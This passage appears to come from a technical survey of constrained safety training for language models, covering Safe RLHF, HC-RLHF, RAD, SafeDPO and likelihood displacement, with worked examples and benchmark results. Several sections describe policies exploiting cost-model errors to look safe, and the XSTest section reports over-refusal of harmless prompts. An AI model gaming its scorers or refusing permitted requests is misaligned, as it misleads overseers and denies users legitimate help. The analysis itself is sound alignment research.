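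Six of the eight predictions fell within the measured interval, and in the other two the model was slightly safer than predicted. At λ = 0.1 the model became less safe than the reference model, because this weight on the safety penalty was too small to offset the effect of the reward.

About 600 prompts were enough for the search to give a stable answer, but with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, it set λ too high, especially for strict limits. This is probably because small samples miss some of the rare, very safe responses that the trained policy would favour, so the calculation underestimates how safe that policy would be.

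*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* derives the same dual function and proves a bound on the error in λ, but the bound is far too loose to guide practice. Even if rewards, costs and λ never exceed 1 in size and β = 1, about 240 million responses per prompt are needed to bring the bound's sampling term below 0.1. Huang and colleagues' measurements are a better guide, and they suggest that a hundred or so responses can be enough.

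### When no weight finds the constrained policy

The equivalence assumes that any distribution over responses is available. A real network can represent only some of them, and then a weighted sum can miss the best policy within the limit. Imagine a network that can learn just three policies:

| Policy | J | Average cost | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.0 | 1 | 2 − λ |
| Middle | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
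| Cautious | 1.0 | −1 | 1 + λ |

With a limit of zero, the middle policy is the best one allowed. But no weight λ makes it the highest-scoring policy, because either the bold or the cautious policy always scores at least 1.5.

Safe RLHF's moving λ doesn't solve this problem. When λ is below 0.5, training favours the bold policy, which breaks the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.5, training favours the cautious policy and λ falls again, so the model swings between the two. A developer could deploy each policy half the time, which meets the limit on average and has a J of at least 1.5, better than the middle policy, but half the users would still be talking to the bold model. When every distribution is allowed, this mixture is itself a policy, which is why the gap disappears.

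The size of the gap for language models has to be measured. A large network can probably imitate a mixture of two of its own policies fairly well. The MoCAN results are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, yet their models came close to predictions that assumed any distribution was possible. However, they checked the predictions for safety, not how much helpfulness the models lost relative to the ideal policy.

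### A weight does not carry over

Even without a gap, λ* is the right weight for only one setup. In the four-response example, λ = 0.48 leaves 39% of responses unsafe at β = 1 but about 1% at β = 0.1. A constraint would lower λ to 0.36 at β = 0.1 and hold the average cost at zero. Anyone who changes the KL penalty, the reward model, the prompts or the starting model has to find λ* again, but can keep the same cost limit provided the cost model's scores still mean the same thing.

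This is a real advantage, but a predictable average cost doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. At β = 0.1 the constrained policy is unsafe 33% of the time, far more often than the policy with the old weight. Or suppose the reference model is already fairly safe, giving A and B 45% of the time each, and C and D 5% each. Training for helpfulness alone now meets the limit, so λ falls to zero and 23% of responses are unsafe, compared with 7% if the weight had stayed at 0.48. A constraint gives the model no incentive to be safer than the limit requires, so a developer who wants the extra safety has to tighten the limit.

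Three further arguments for constraints apply to deep learning in general. First, trying seven weights takes seven training runs for one objective and 343 for every combination across three, whereas three multipliers can adjust during a single run. Second, a multiplier that keeps rising is a sign that the model may be unable to meet the limit. Third, the final λ measures how fast J would improve if the limit were relaxed. In the example, raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 would increase J by slightly less than 0.05. Huang and colleagues' calculation offers most of these benefits without adjusting a multiplier during training, as long as the scorers exist before training starts.

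### Safe RLHF against seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues got better results by adapting the weight during training, as Safe RLHF does, than by fixing it. If a fixed weight can reproduce the constrained solution, the two methods should tie when the weight is right. The team trained Alpaca-7B on r − νc with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare each model with the original on helpfulness and harmlessness. At 0.01 and 0.5 the models became more helpful but less harmless, and at 5, 10 and 100 they became more harmless but less helpful. The models trained at 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

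The small number of weights tested can't fully explain why Safe RLHF did better than the models trained with fixed weights. With only seven weights, the best one could easily lie between two that were tested. In the four-response example, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 to 2 cuts unsafe responses from 38% to 12% to 0.7% and raises refusals from 11% to 24% to 50%. But in theory, a model with a slightly wrong weight is still on the Pareto front, at a different point, so it should be better than the constrained model on one objective. Dai and colleagues drew a curve through the results for fixed weights, and Safe RLHF did better than the curve.

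The runs may also have differed in their KL penalty. Safe RLHF divides r − λc by 1 + λ but leaves the KL term at β/2, so the penalty's strength relative to r − λc is β(1 + λ)/2, which grows with λ. In a fixed-weight run with an ordinary penalty, it stays at β. In the four-response example, a weight of 3 produces 73% refusals with an ordinary penalty of β = 1 and 61% with Safe RLHF's penalty, which is 2 at that weight. Dai and colleagues don't report the KL settings of the fixed-weight runs. If these runs used a constant β, the two methods traced different fronts.

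A third possibility is that the path training takes matters. The theory compares fully optimized policies, but PPO stops well before any optimum, after a few passes through the prompts. While the model is unsafe, a high λ concentrates training on removing harm, and once the limit is met, a lower λ lets training return to helpfulness. In a limited number of steps, this may improve the policy more than a fixed weight would. Changing λ may also give the policy less time to exploit errors in either scorer. That would improve GPT-4's verdicts without improving the scores the policy was trained on, which are the only scores the equivalence covers.

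I suspect the schedule and the KL penalty explain more of the result than the grid does, but the experiment can't separate their effects. Ordinary variation between training runs could also matter, since one method was compared against seven settings. Wei and colleagues' comparison for primal-dual DPO has the same weakness, since its fixed values were all whole numbers.

### The case for a fixed penalty

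A developer could avoid both searching for λ* and adjusting it by using Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty from Certifiable Safe RLHF, which applies only to cost above the limit. By the earlier inequality, if a policy exceeds the limit by v, its J can be at most λ*v higher than that of the constrained optimum. With any penalty rate above λ*, the penalty is larger than this gain, so the policy scores lower than the constrained optimum.

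A developer therefore needs only an upper bound on λ*, and one safe policy is enough to supply it. If that policy is below the limit by an amount s, then

λ* ≤ (J of the helpfulness-only policy − J of the safe policy) / s

In the four-response example, always giving A has a J of 2 − log 4, or 0.61, and its cost is 1 below the limit of zero. The helpfulness-only policy has a J of 2.05, so λ* is at most (2.05 − 0.61)/1 = 1.44. This bound is three times the true value. The overestimate does no harm in a penalty that applies only to cost above the limit, but a plain weight of 1.44 on all cost would push the model towards refusals.

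The penalty also has an advantage over a plain weight when the network can't represent every policy. In the example with three policies, no weighted sum selects the middle policy, but a penalty above 0.8 on excess cost does, because the cautious policy's score no longer improves for being further below the limit.

Kim and colleagues' bound for SafeDPO also supports penalising each unsafe response by a fixed amount. For the four-response example, it gives a conservative penalty of 7.6, which reduces unsafe responses to 0.14%. A penalty of 5.6 would be enough to keep them under 1%. The larger penalty does little harm here because neither A nor B is penalised. The bound also needs only rough information about the reference model. If that model's minimum chance of answering safely were 1% instead of 50%, the sufficient penalty would rise only to about 12.2.

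### What happened with a large penalty in practice

Pandit and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than the argument above. They prove that the excess cost is at most ε if the penalty is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The proof assumes that the best constrained policy has a non-negative average reward, but rewards can be negative, so the minimum penalty should be 2R_max/ε. The proof also leaves out the KL term.

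Experiments by Pandit and colleagues also show that the size of the penalty matters more than theory predicts. When the penalty varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts (which try to trick a model into unsafe answers) remained unsafe. With a fixed penalty of 30, every response fell within the safe region, but helpfulness scores dropped sharply. The researchers chose a moderate fixed value by trying several, so the developer still has to tune a weight.

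Noise could explain the loss of helpfulness. Training estimates the average cost from small batches, and some batches exceed the limit by chance even when the policy meets it. The penalty pushes cost down in those batches but has no effect in the others, so only the reward pushes cost back up. The two forces roughly balance when the share of batches over the limit equals λ*/λ. If λ* were 0.5, that share would be one in ten with a penalty of 5, but only one in sixty with a penalty of 30. To exceed the limit so rarely, the policy would have to stay well below it, so a larger penalty works like a stricter limit.

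The comparison between penalties of 3–10 and 30 doesn't show that fixed penalties beat adaptive ones, because the penalties also differed in size. The human comparison with Safe RLHF, where the win rates were 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, doesn't show this either, because the cost model also changed.

### Applying the price when the model answers

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA) does not train the language model. It calculates λ* from a small set of prompts, as MoCAN does. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes several responses, and the system returns the one with the highest r − λ*c, a method called best-of-N sampling. LARA can also guide the choice of each token, although the calculated λ is then only a heuristic.

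In tests on BeaverTails prompts with two 3-billion-parameter models, smaller values of λ led to costs above the limit, while larger values met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The tests used no training schedule, so the result supports the view that choosing the weight is useful in itself.

λ* suits best-of-N less well than *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* suggests. The dual function assumes that the policy chooses responses in proportion to exp((r − λc)/β), whereas best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring sample. In the four-response example with λ = 0.48 and 16 samples, best-of-N returns A 99% of the time, with an average cost of about −0.97 instead of zero. If λ falls just below one third, C overtakes A, and best-of-N returns C, the harmful instructions, 99% of the time. With many prompts, these jumps happen at different values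 of λ, so the average cost changes smoothly, but λ* should still be checked with the sampling method that will use it.

LARA also depends on its calibration prompts resembling those that users send. One suggested precaution is to recalculate λ on many random resamples of the calibration set and use a value near the top of the resulting range. This choice is more cautious, but it can't account for kinds of prompts missing from the calibration set.

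According to the Beaver reward and cost models, best-of-N with λ* = 0.6 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless for the Llama model. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, however, changing λ from 0 to 0.6 to 2 made little difference to best-of-N. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini not clearly distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That is plausible, but a higher λ may instead have mostly selected responses that score well on cost models, with less effect on actual harm. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

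### An experiment that would settle it

The dispute over moving weights needs a comparison in which only the movement differs. A researcher would first run Safe RLHF several times, recording λ at every step, and then train new models from the same starting point with the same prompts, number of steps and learning rate:

- one group with λ fixed at the value where the adaptive runs settled
- one group with λ fixed at the value MoCAN calculates in advance
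- one group that replays the λ recorded in an earlier run, without responding to the new model's cost
- one group with a fine grid of fixed weights around the first value

The KL penalty would need to have the same strength relative to r − λc in all groups, which means either scaling β in the fixed runs or holding it constant in the adaptive ones. Each setting needs several runs, with results reported for training scores, KL divergence, and human judgements of harm and helpfulness.

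If the first group matches Safe RLHF, the constraint helped only by selecting a weight. If only the replayed schedule matches it, how λ changes during training matters, and developers could use a planned schedule without measuring cost as they train. If neither matches it, adjusting λ in response to measured cost is itself valuable, presumably because each run needs a slightly different λ at each stage.

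To test the more practical claim, researchers would make a second comparison, choosing a limit and a weight that produce equally safe models in one setup, then changing the starting model or the mix of prompts and training again with both unchanged. People would label the responses so that neither method could look good merely by satisfying the cost model. The comparison should also include the computing time spent finding the weight and tuning how fast λ changes, since the constrained method may only replace the first search with the second.

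## What each guarantee covers

Researchers often write that a training method "guarantees" safety, but they don't all mean the same thing. Some proofs describe an ideal policy, others the network that a developer ends up with. Some limit harm on average, others rule it out in every response. The methods in earlier sections make four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Who makes it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
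| The training objective has the right optimum | DPO, MODPO, BFPO, SACPO, PECAN | The trained network may be far from the optimum |
| The average cost exceeds the limit by no more than a stated error | Primal-dual DPO, SACPO's error bounds | Safe answers offset harmful ones, and the error can be huge |
| The average cost is within the limit, with stated confidence | HC-RLHF | Safe answers offset harmful ones |
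| No response is unsafe | SafeDPO | It describes an optimum that training never reaches |

Safe RLHF aims to keep average cost within a limit, but Dai and colleagues don't prove that a trained model will meet that limit. LARA applies λ when the model answers, and its proof covers how accurately a small set of prompts determines λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes the resulting safety limit as a soft limit on expected cost.

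Average cost and the share of harmful responses can rank two models differently. Kim and colleagues scored Safe RLHF and SafeDPO with a public cost model very similar to the one used in Safe RLHF's training. Safe RLHF had the lower average cost (−11.8, compared with −7.65 for SafeDPO), but 8.75% of its responses were scored as harmful (a cost above zero), compared with 4% of SafeDPO's. Safe RLHF would therefore meet a limit of −8 on average cost and SafeDPO would not, even though SafeDPO produced fewer harmful responses.

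### HC-RLHF: a test before release

High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) adds a statistical test to constrained training. Chittepu and colleagues built it on the Seldonian framework, a general design for machine learning in which the user defines unacceptable behaviour and chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of getting a solution that shows it. The method has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
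2. Train a policy for helpfulness under a stricter cost limit than the one that has to hold.
3. Have the trained policy answer the held-out prompts, and score its answers with the cost model.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the policy's true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

With m held-out responses whose costs have a standard deviation of s, the bound is

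upper bound = sample mean + t · s/√m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ. For δ = 0.1 and a large sample, t is about 1.28.

Suppose the limit is zero, and 4,000 responses have a mean cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 3. The margin is 1.28 × 3/√4000, or 0.06, so the bound is about −0.44 and the model passes. With only 50 responses and the same mean and standard deviation, the margin would be 0.55 and the bound +0.05, so the developer would get no model.

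The test bounds only the average cost. If the costs in this example followed a normal distribution, 43% of the responses would have a cost above zero. Testing more responses would tighten the bound on the average but would not change that share.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, HC-RLHF returns either a model whose true average cost is within the limit or "No Solution Found". This holds because HC-RLHF returns a model that breaks the limit only if the calculated bound is within the limit but the true average is above it. The bound is then below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ.

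This requires independent held-out responses and a normally distributed sample mean, which is a good approximation for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that costs stay within a known range. That version is much harder to pass. If costs in the example could lie between −20 and 20, the margin would be 0.68 instead of 0.06, and the model would fail.

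The stricter limit in step 2 makes a pass more likely. Training requires

sample mean + K · s ≤ limit, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

where B is the number of responses in a training batch and n is the size of the held-out set. The inflated margin allows for the fact that a policy tends to look safer on prompts it has trained on. With batches of 64, a standard deviation of 3 and 4,000 held-out responses, the average cost in training would have to be about −2.1 to meet a limit of zero. Because the margin grows with s, training also favours policies whose costs vary less.

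### What the confidence applies to

The probability δ covers all runs of the method, including those that return nothing, so it isn't the probability that a returned model is unsafe. If training always produced models slightly over the limit, nearly one in ten would pass the test, which the theorem allows, and every model that passed would break the limit.

Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee further. A developer who trains ten such models and tests each on fresh prompts has roughly a 65% chance that at least one passes. Dividing δ by the number of attempts would restore the original confidence but require a wider margin.

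The proof also counts "No Solution Found" as safe, which is reasonable if the developer then deploys nothing. Chittepu and colleagues mention reverting to a base model as one option, but a base model may be less safe than the candidate that failed. Before Safe RLHF training, for instance, crowdworkers judged more than half of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful.

### Thirty trials and five limits

To check the theorem, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a cost limit of zero and δ = 0.1. Each run used 1,000 examples resampled from the same data. No returned model's average cost on a large held-out dataset exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent runs would all succeed only about 4% of the time.

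Every candidate passed its safety test, so the trials include no example of the test rejecting an unsafe model. They mainly show that training under the stricter limit produced models that passed by a margin.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 72,000 examples for training and another 4,000 for the safety test. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run, but the pattern is consistent with how the methods work. Safe RLHF trains the model towards an average cost equal to the limit, so a small error can put it over, while HC-RLHF trains towards a lower value. Setting a stricter limit than necessary for Safe RLHF would probably give much of the same benefit, though only the safety test would provide the stated confidence.

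### RAD: limiting the whole distribution

RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), the method from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compares all of a policy's costs with those of the reference model. The four-response example shows why this could be useful. The reference model has an average cost of zero and gives the worst response, the harmful, detailed instructions (C), 25% of the time. The constrained policy that just meets a limit of zero has the same average cost but gives that response 32% of the time.

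Let Q(q) be the cost at position q when a policy's responses are ranked from least to most costly, with q running from 0 to 1. RAD's ideal, first-order stochastic dominance, would rule this policy out, because it requires the new Q(q) to be no higher than the reference model's at any position. The looser constraint that Chittepu and colleagues use in practice is

average over q of max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) ≥ κ

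Because this ignores deteriorations, it would accept the zero-limit policy with κ = 0.2. That policy's improvements add up to about 0.22 and its deteriorations to about 0.21.

The guarantee therefore includes a correction. For any weighted average of costs in which the weights follow the ranking,

new risk ≤ reference risk − κ + weighted deterioration

provided the constraint uses the same weights. Equal weights give the ordinary average. Putting all the weight on the worst 10% of responses, for example, gives a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of those responses. RAD guarantees an improvement of κ only if the deterioration vanishes. Chittepu and colleagues write that it typically approaches zero late in training, but the proof doesn't establish that.

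In the experiments, the version trained on CVaR had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but, as intended, lower costs among its most harmful responses. Five of the seven versions beat Safe RLHF on the measure each was trained to improve. For two of those five, the difference was about as large as the variation among three training runs.

Even full dominance would leave some harm. In the four-response example, the policy with an average cost of −1 dominates the reference model at every position and still gives unsafe responses about 10% of the time. Dominance is also relative to the reference model, so it guarantees little safety if that model is very harmful. RAD has no held-out test either, so it provides no measure of how confident a developer should be that a trained model meets the constraint.

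### Harm as the cost model measures it

These constraints apply to a cost model's scores or to safety labels rather than to harm itself, and both the scores and the labels contain errors. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model in each of three rounds of Safe RLHF, and a final one on data from all three. These models ranked 70% to 76% of response pairs correctly. The first round's model correctly classified 96% of responses as safe or unsafe, but accuracy was about 85% in the second round and 86% in the third. The later rounds included prompts from attacks on the model, which may have been harder to judge.

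Suppose half of a model's responses are unsafe and the cost model misclassifies 14% of the safe ones and 14% of the unsafe ones. If a developer kept only the responses with predicted costs below zero, 14% of those kept would still be unsafe.

Training against the cost model can make this worse, since a policy may learn to give responses that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Kim and colleagues found signs of this overoptimization. When they used scorers very similar to those in Safe RLHF's training, Safe RLHF had by far the best average scores for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Its lead disappeared when they used independently trained scorers or GPT-based judges.

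HC-RLHF's test uses new prompts but the same cost model as training, so a policy that exploits the cost model's errors could pass easily. The test would be more informative if a separate cost model or human labellers scored the held-out responses.

HC-RLHF's zero point is also arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on comparisons alone. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the fit to those comparisons unchanged but turn the pass in the earlier example into a clear failure. Restoring Safe RLHF's classification terms would fix this. The problem affects RAD less, because a constant added to every cost cancels when RAD compares two policies.

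HC-RLHF's guarantee also assumes that users will send prompts from the same distribution as the held-out set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that new phrasing and deliberate attacks can break this assumption. For example, a model might have an average cost of −3 on ordinary prompts and +4 on attacks. If attacks make up 5% of the test prompts, its overall average is −2.65. If they make up half of the prompts after release, the average rises to +0.5, even though the model's behaviour on each kind of prompt hasn't changed.

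### SafeDPO approaches zero without reaching it

SafeDPO's claim that no response is unsafe comes from its relabelled data, in which a safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one. Without the optional margin, the loss on such a pair is −log σ(g), where g is the gap between their implied rewards. The loss is 0.69 when g is 0, 0.05 when g is 3 and 0.00005 when g is 10. It keeps falling as g grows, so no finite gap minimises it. A language model with finite scores also gives every possible text a probability above zero, so training can approach the policy in the proof but never reach it.

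This matters little for responses in the training data. The gap g is β times a difference in log-probabilities, and Kim and colleagues set β to 0.1. Even a gap of 0.69 then makes the unsafe response 1,000 times less likely, relative to the safe one, than it was under the reference model.

Responses outside the training data are a bigger problem. Suppose the poor harmful advice (D) in the four-response example never appears in a pair. The best policy gives A 88% of the time and the refusal (B) 12%. But a policy that gives D 90% of the time, A 8.8% and B 1.2% has exactly the same loss, because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses in the data. Kim and colleagues prove that their relabelled loss equals the loss for the ideal safe reward, but neither loss depends on the probability of D.

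Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because it trains on the policy's own responses. If D became common, it would appear in the samples and the cost model would score it. This helps only if the cost model scores D as harmful.

In practice, SafeDPO works on new prompts because networks generalise beyond their training pairs. In Kim and colleagues' main tests, a cost model classified about 97% of SafeDPO's responses as harmless, and human annotators judged 94% safe. These results are good, but they were measured on particular prompts and don't follow from the theorem alone.

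### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO can also make a preferred response less likely. Training raises its probability relative to the rejected response's, but the loss doesn't constrain either probability on its own. Suppose the two safe responses, A and B, both start at 25%, and training lowers A to 7.4% and B to 1%. A is now 7.4 times as likely as B, which matches the preference labels, so the loss on this pair is at its minimum. The other 92% of the probability has gone to the two harmful responses.

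Razin, Malladi and colleagues called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely.

They trace the effect to the vectors a model uses to represent words and texts. DPO moves the model along the difference between the vectors of the two responses. If the responses are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remainder can point towards something unrelated to the preferred response, or even opposite to it.

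Razin and colleagues used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the training pairs whose two responses were most similar, as measured by the model's internal vectors, prevented the drop. This worked better than adding a loss term for imitating the preferred responses.

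Later research treats displacement as a general tendency of DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on how DPO tends to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and looks for losses that avoid this. In experiments with a 410-million-parameter model, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that the lost probability moves to outputs the model already considered very likely. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several groups attribute displacement to pairs whose two responses are similar, though they measure similarity differently. It also notes that DPO tends to harm mathematical reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

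For SafeDPO, the risk of a collapse like the one in Razin and colleagues' experiment probably comes from pairs of two safe responses, especially two similar refusals. Pairs of a safe and an unsafe response usually differ more, and training on them directly lowers the probability of harmful responses. Kim and colleagues' results show no such collapse, but SafeDPO's loss does not rule it out.

### When DPO and RLHF have different optima

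A recent theorem challenges the first kind of claim, that DPO has the same optimum as RLHF. According to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the two are equivalent only if every training pair satisfies

log[π_ref(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] > −(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))/β

When a pair breaks this condition, the worse response is so much more likely under the reference model that even the best RLHF policy doesn't make the better one more likely. Suppose a harmful response is 100 times as likely as a safe one under the reference model, the safe response's reward is 1 point higher, and β = 1. The best RLHF policy still makes the harmful response about 37 times as likely as the safe one.

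The theorem seems to put the dividing line in the wrong place. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues explain that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the reference model prefers. The optima differ because each pair is labelled in only one direction, so DPO pushes the gap between the two responses towards infinity while RLHF's best gap stays finite. The same happens with pairs that satisfy the theorem's condition. If labels instead split in the proportions that Bradley-Terry predicts, such as 73 to 27 for a reward gap of 1, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whether or not the pairs satisfy the condition.

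The condition identifies pairs where the KL penalty outweighs the preference. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the pairs they tested violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. This figure may reflect length more than quality, because a longer response usually has a much lower total probability. The log-ratios on the left of the inequality had a standard deviation of about 47, while the reward term averaged 0.20.

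A poor reference model can still cause practical problems, because DPO's steps shrink as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still gives the worse response a higher probability. For a pair whose log-ratio starts at −47, the factor that scales the step falls from 0.5 to about 0.01 by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability. SafeDPO's margin largely solves this for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

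Yang and colleagues propose their own margin in a method called constrained preference optimization (CPO). They prove that, with a large enough margin, the optimum favours the preferred response in every training pair. Like SafeDPO's proof, this guarantee doesn't cover responses missing from the data. To test CPO, they made the reference model worse by training it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. With this weaker reference model, DPO's length-corrected win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 15% to 17%, compared with 24% to 28% for CPO. None of their tests measured safety.

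### A better fit can be less safe

Even for responses in the data, fitting the labels more closely doesn't always make a model safer. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. They estimated each response's mutual information with the prompt from how much the prompt reduced the model's uncertainty about the next words. They treat this as a measure of how well the model understands the response.

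They then divided the data into a balanced half, where the two responses in a pair had similar scores, and an unbalanced half. Ordinary DPO produced larger reward gaps on the unbalanced half, which means it fitted those labels better, but models trained on the balanced half were safer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the advantage was 1.28 percentage points on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to attacks, and 4 points on XSTest, which includes unsafe requests and harmless ones that look unsafe. A Qwen model showed a similar pattern.

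Zhao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: the model memorises particular responses instead of learning what makes a response safer. The differences are modest, and the two halves may have differed in other ways. Still, a low training loss appears to be weak evidence of safety on new prompts.

Balanced DPO gives less weight to whichever response in a pair the model has learned better. With unequal weights, the β log Z(x) terms in DPO's derivation no longer cancel, so the new loss doesn't keep DPO's theoretical link to the RLHF optimum. It still improved safety on StrongREJECT by 8.01% over the baseline methods for Qwen-2-7B-Instruct.

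### Testing a model from any method

Defenders of preference losses can reply that PPO doesn't reach its theoretical optimum either, and that many proofs for constrained training don't apply to the final policy. Developers can reduce some of DPO's problems by filtering out pairs of similar responses, adding responses from the current policy, and comparing how often the model refuses before and after training.

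HC-RLHF's guarantee doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. The proof uses only the held-out responses and their scores, so a developer could run the same test on a model trained with SafeDPO, SACPO or a fixed weight. The training method affects how often models pass and how helpful they are, but passing provides the same statistical assurance whichever method was used.

People could label each held-out response as safe or unsafe, and the developer could put an upper bound on the share of unsafe responses instead of on the average cost. If 5 of 1,000 independent responses were unsafe, the developer could say with 90% confidence that the true share was below 1%. Very safe answers could no longer offset harmful ones, and the policy would have had no chance to exploit the scorer, although the labels could still be wrong.

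Such a test can't support a claim of zero harm. Even if every sampled response is safe, it takes 230 responses to show with 90% confidence that the unsafe rate is below 1%, and about 2.3 million to show that it is below one in a million. Developers could run separate tests for different kinds of request, including known attacks, so that good behaviour on ordinary prompts couldn't offset failures elsewhere. They would need to divide δ among the tests, and the results still wouldn't cover attacks that nobody had thought to include.

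## How the trained models behave

The proofs describe ideal policies, so only tests can show what trained models do. The fairest way to compare methods is to train copies of one model on the same data, each with a different method, then count each copy's harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests and useful answers. The experiments on SafeDPO come closest to this design.

### SafeDPO and its rivals

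Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned the reproduction of Alpaca-7B on example answers from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. This dataset has about 27,000 training entries and 3,000 test entries. Each entry contains two responses, a safety label for each, and preferences between them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The fine-tuned model ("untreated" below) was the starting point for SafeDPO, Safe RLHF and three versions of DPO. For SACPO and P-SACPO, they used finished models that the methods' developers had released.

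Every model answered 798 test prompts. GPT-4 and the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the answers. On the reward scale, the untreated model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness scores 10.

| Training | Helpfulness (reward model) | Harmless (cost model) | Helpfulness (GPT-4) | Harmless (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0 | 45.5% | 4.25 | 53.0% |
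| DPO on helpfulness | 10 | 37.6% | 4.32 | 43.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 0.52 | 75.7% | 6.69 | 83.8% |
| DPO, pairs with unsafe winners deleted | 9.08 | 49.8% | 5.43 | 58.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.23 | 89.0% | 7.68 | 96.6% |
| SACPO | 2.80 | 89.6% | 7.59 | 96.1% |
| P-SACPO | 3.88 | 85.5% | 7.69 | 94.1% |
| SafeDPO | 4.61 | 96.9% | 8.14 | 100% |

SafeDPO was the safest model according to both judges, and slightly more helpful than Safe RLHF. The cost model scored SafeDPO's answer as safe and Safe RLHF's as harmful on 72 prompts, and the reverse on 9.

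The result held when the researchers used each method to train models with three random seeds. SafeDPO's average helpfulness was 4.38 (standard error 0.11), and Safe RLHF's was 3.25 (standard error 0.54). SafeDPO also had the lower average cost, at −6.2 compared with −2.7. Safe RLHF's results varied much more between runs, so a single run is a poor guide to its performance.

Part of SafeDPO's lead comes from its safety margin, Δ. Adding the same margin of 10 to DPO trained on harmlessness raised its share of harmless answers from 77% to 94% and its helpfulness score from 1.04 to 3.43, compared with 97% and 4.86 for SafeDPO. The margin therefore closed most of the gap, although Kim and colleagues conclude that relabelling the pairs matters more. Relabelling does help, since SafeDPO without a margin was already about as safe as Safe RLHF.

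### Human ratings

Five people who had passed a screening test rated two answers from each of three models to 100 of the test questions:

| Model | Rated safe | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 43.0% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

SafeDPO and Safe RLHF effectively tied. Their safety ratings differ by about one percentage point, or roughly two answers out of 200.

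Safety training seems to have made the model much less helpful, but this depends on what the raters counted as help. One question came from someone who wanted to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. Under the rating instructions, tips for doing this counted as "helpful" and advice on managing frustration counted as "not helpful", so a model couldn't be rated both safe and helpful on questions like this.

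At least 44.2% of SafeDPO's answers must have been both safe and helpful, since 94.3% were safe and 49.9% were helpful. For the untreated model, that share can't be above 43%, because only 43% of its answers were safe. SafeDPO's overall loss of helpfulness therefore came entirely from a drop in answers that were helpful but harmful. By the same calculation, at least 42.9% of Safe RLHF's answers were both safe and helpful.

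### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Prompts from a safety dataset are of little use for measuring over-refusal, because models should refuse many of them. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, some of which sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge the answers and counted partial refusals as refusals.

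| Training | Safe prompts refused | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, pairs with unsafe winners deleted | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

On XSTest, SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts and Safe RLHF refused 8. SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the 200 unsafe prompts, while Safe RLHF gave 31. Which model is better depends on how serious Safe RLHF's harmful answers were and how often users send each kind of prompt. The refusal counts don't show how often either model would refuse everyday requests, because XSTest's safe prompts are much more likely to trigger a mistaken refusal. Zero harmful answers to 200 prompts is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

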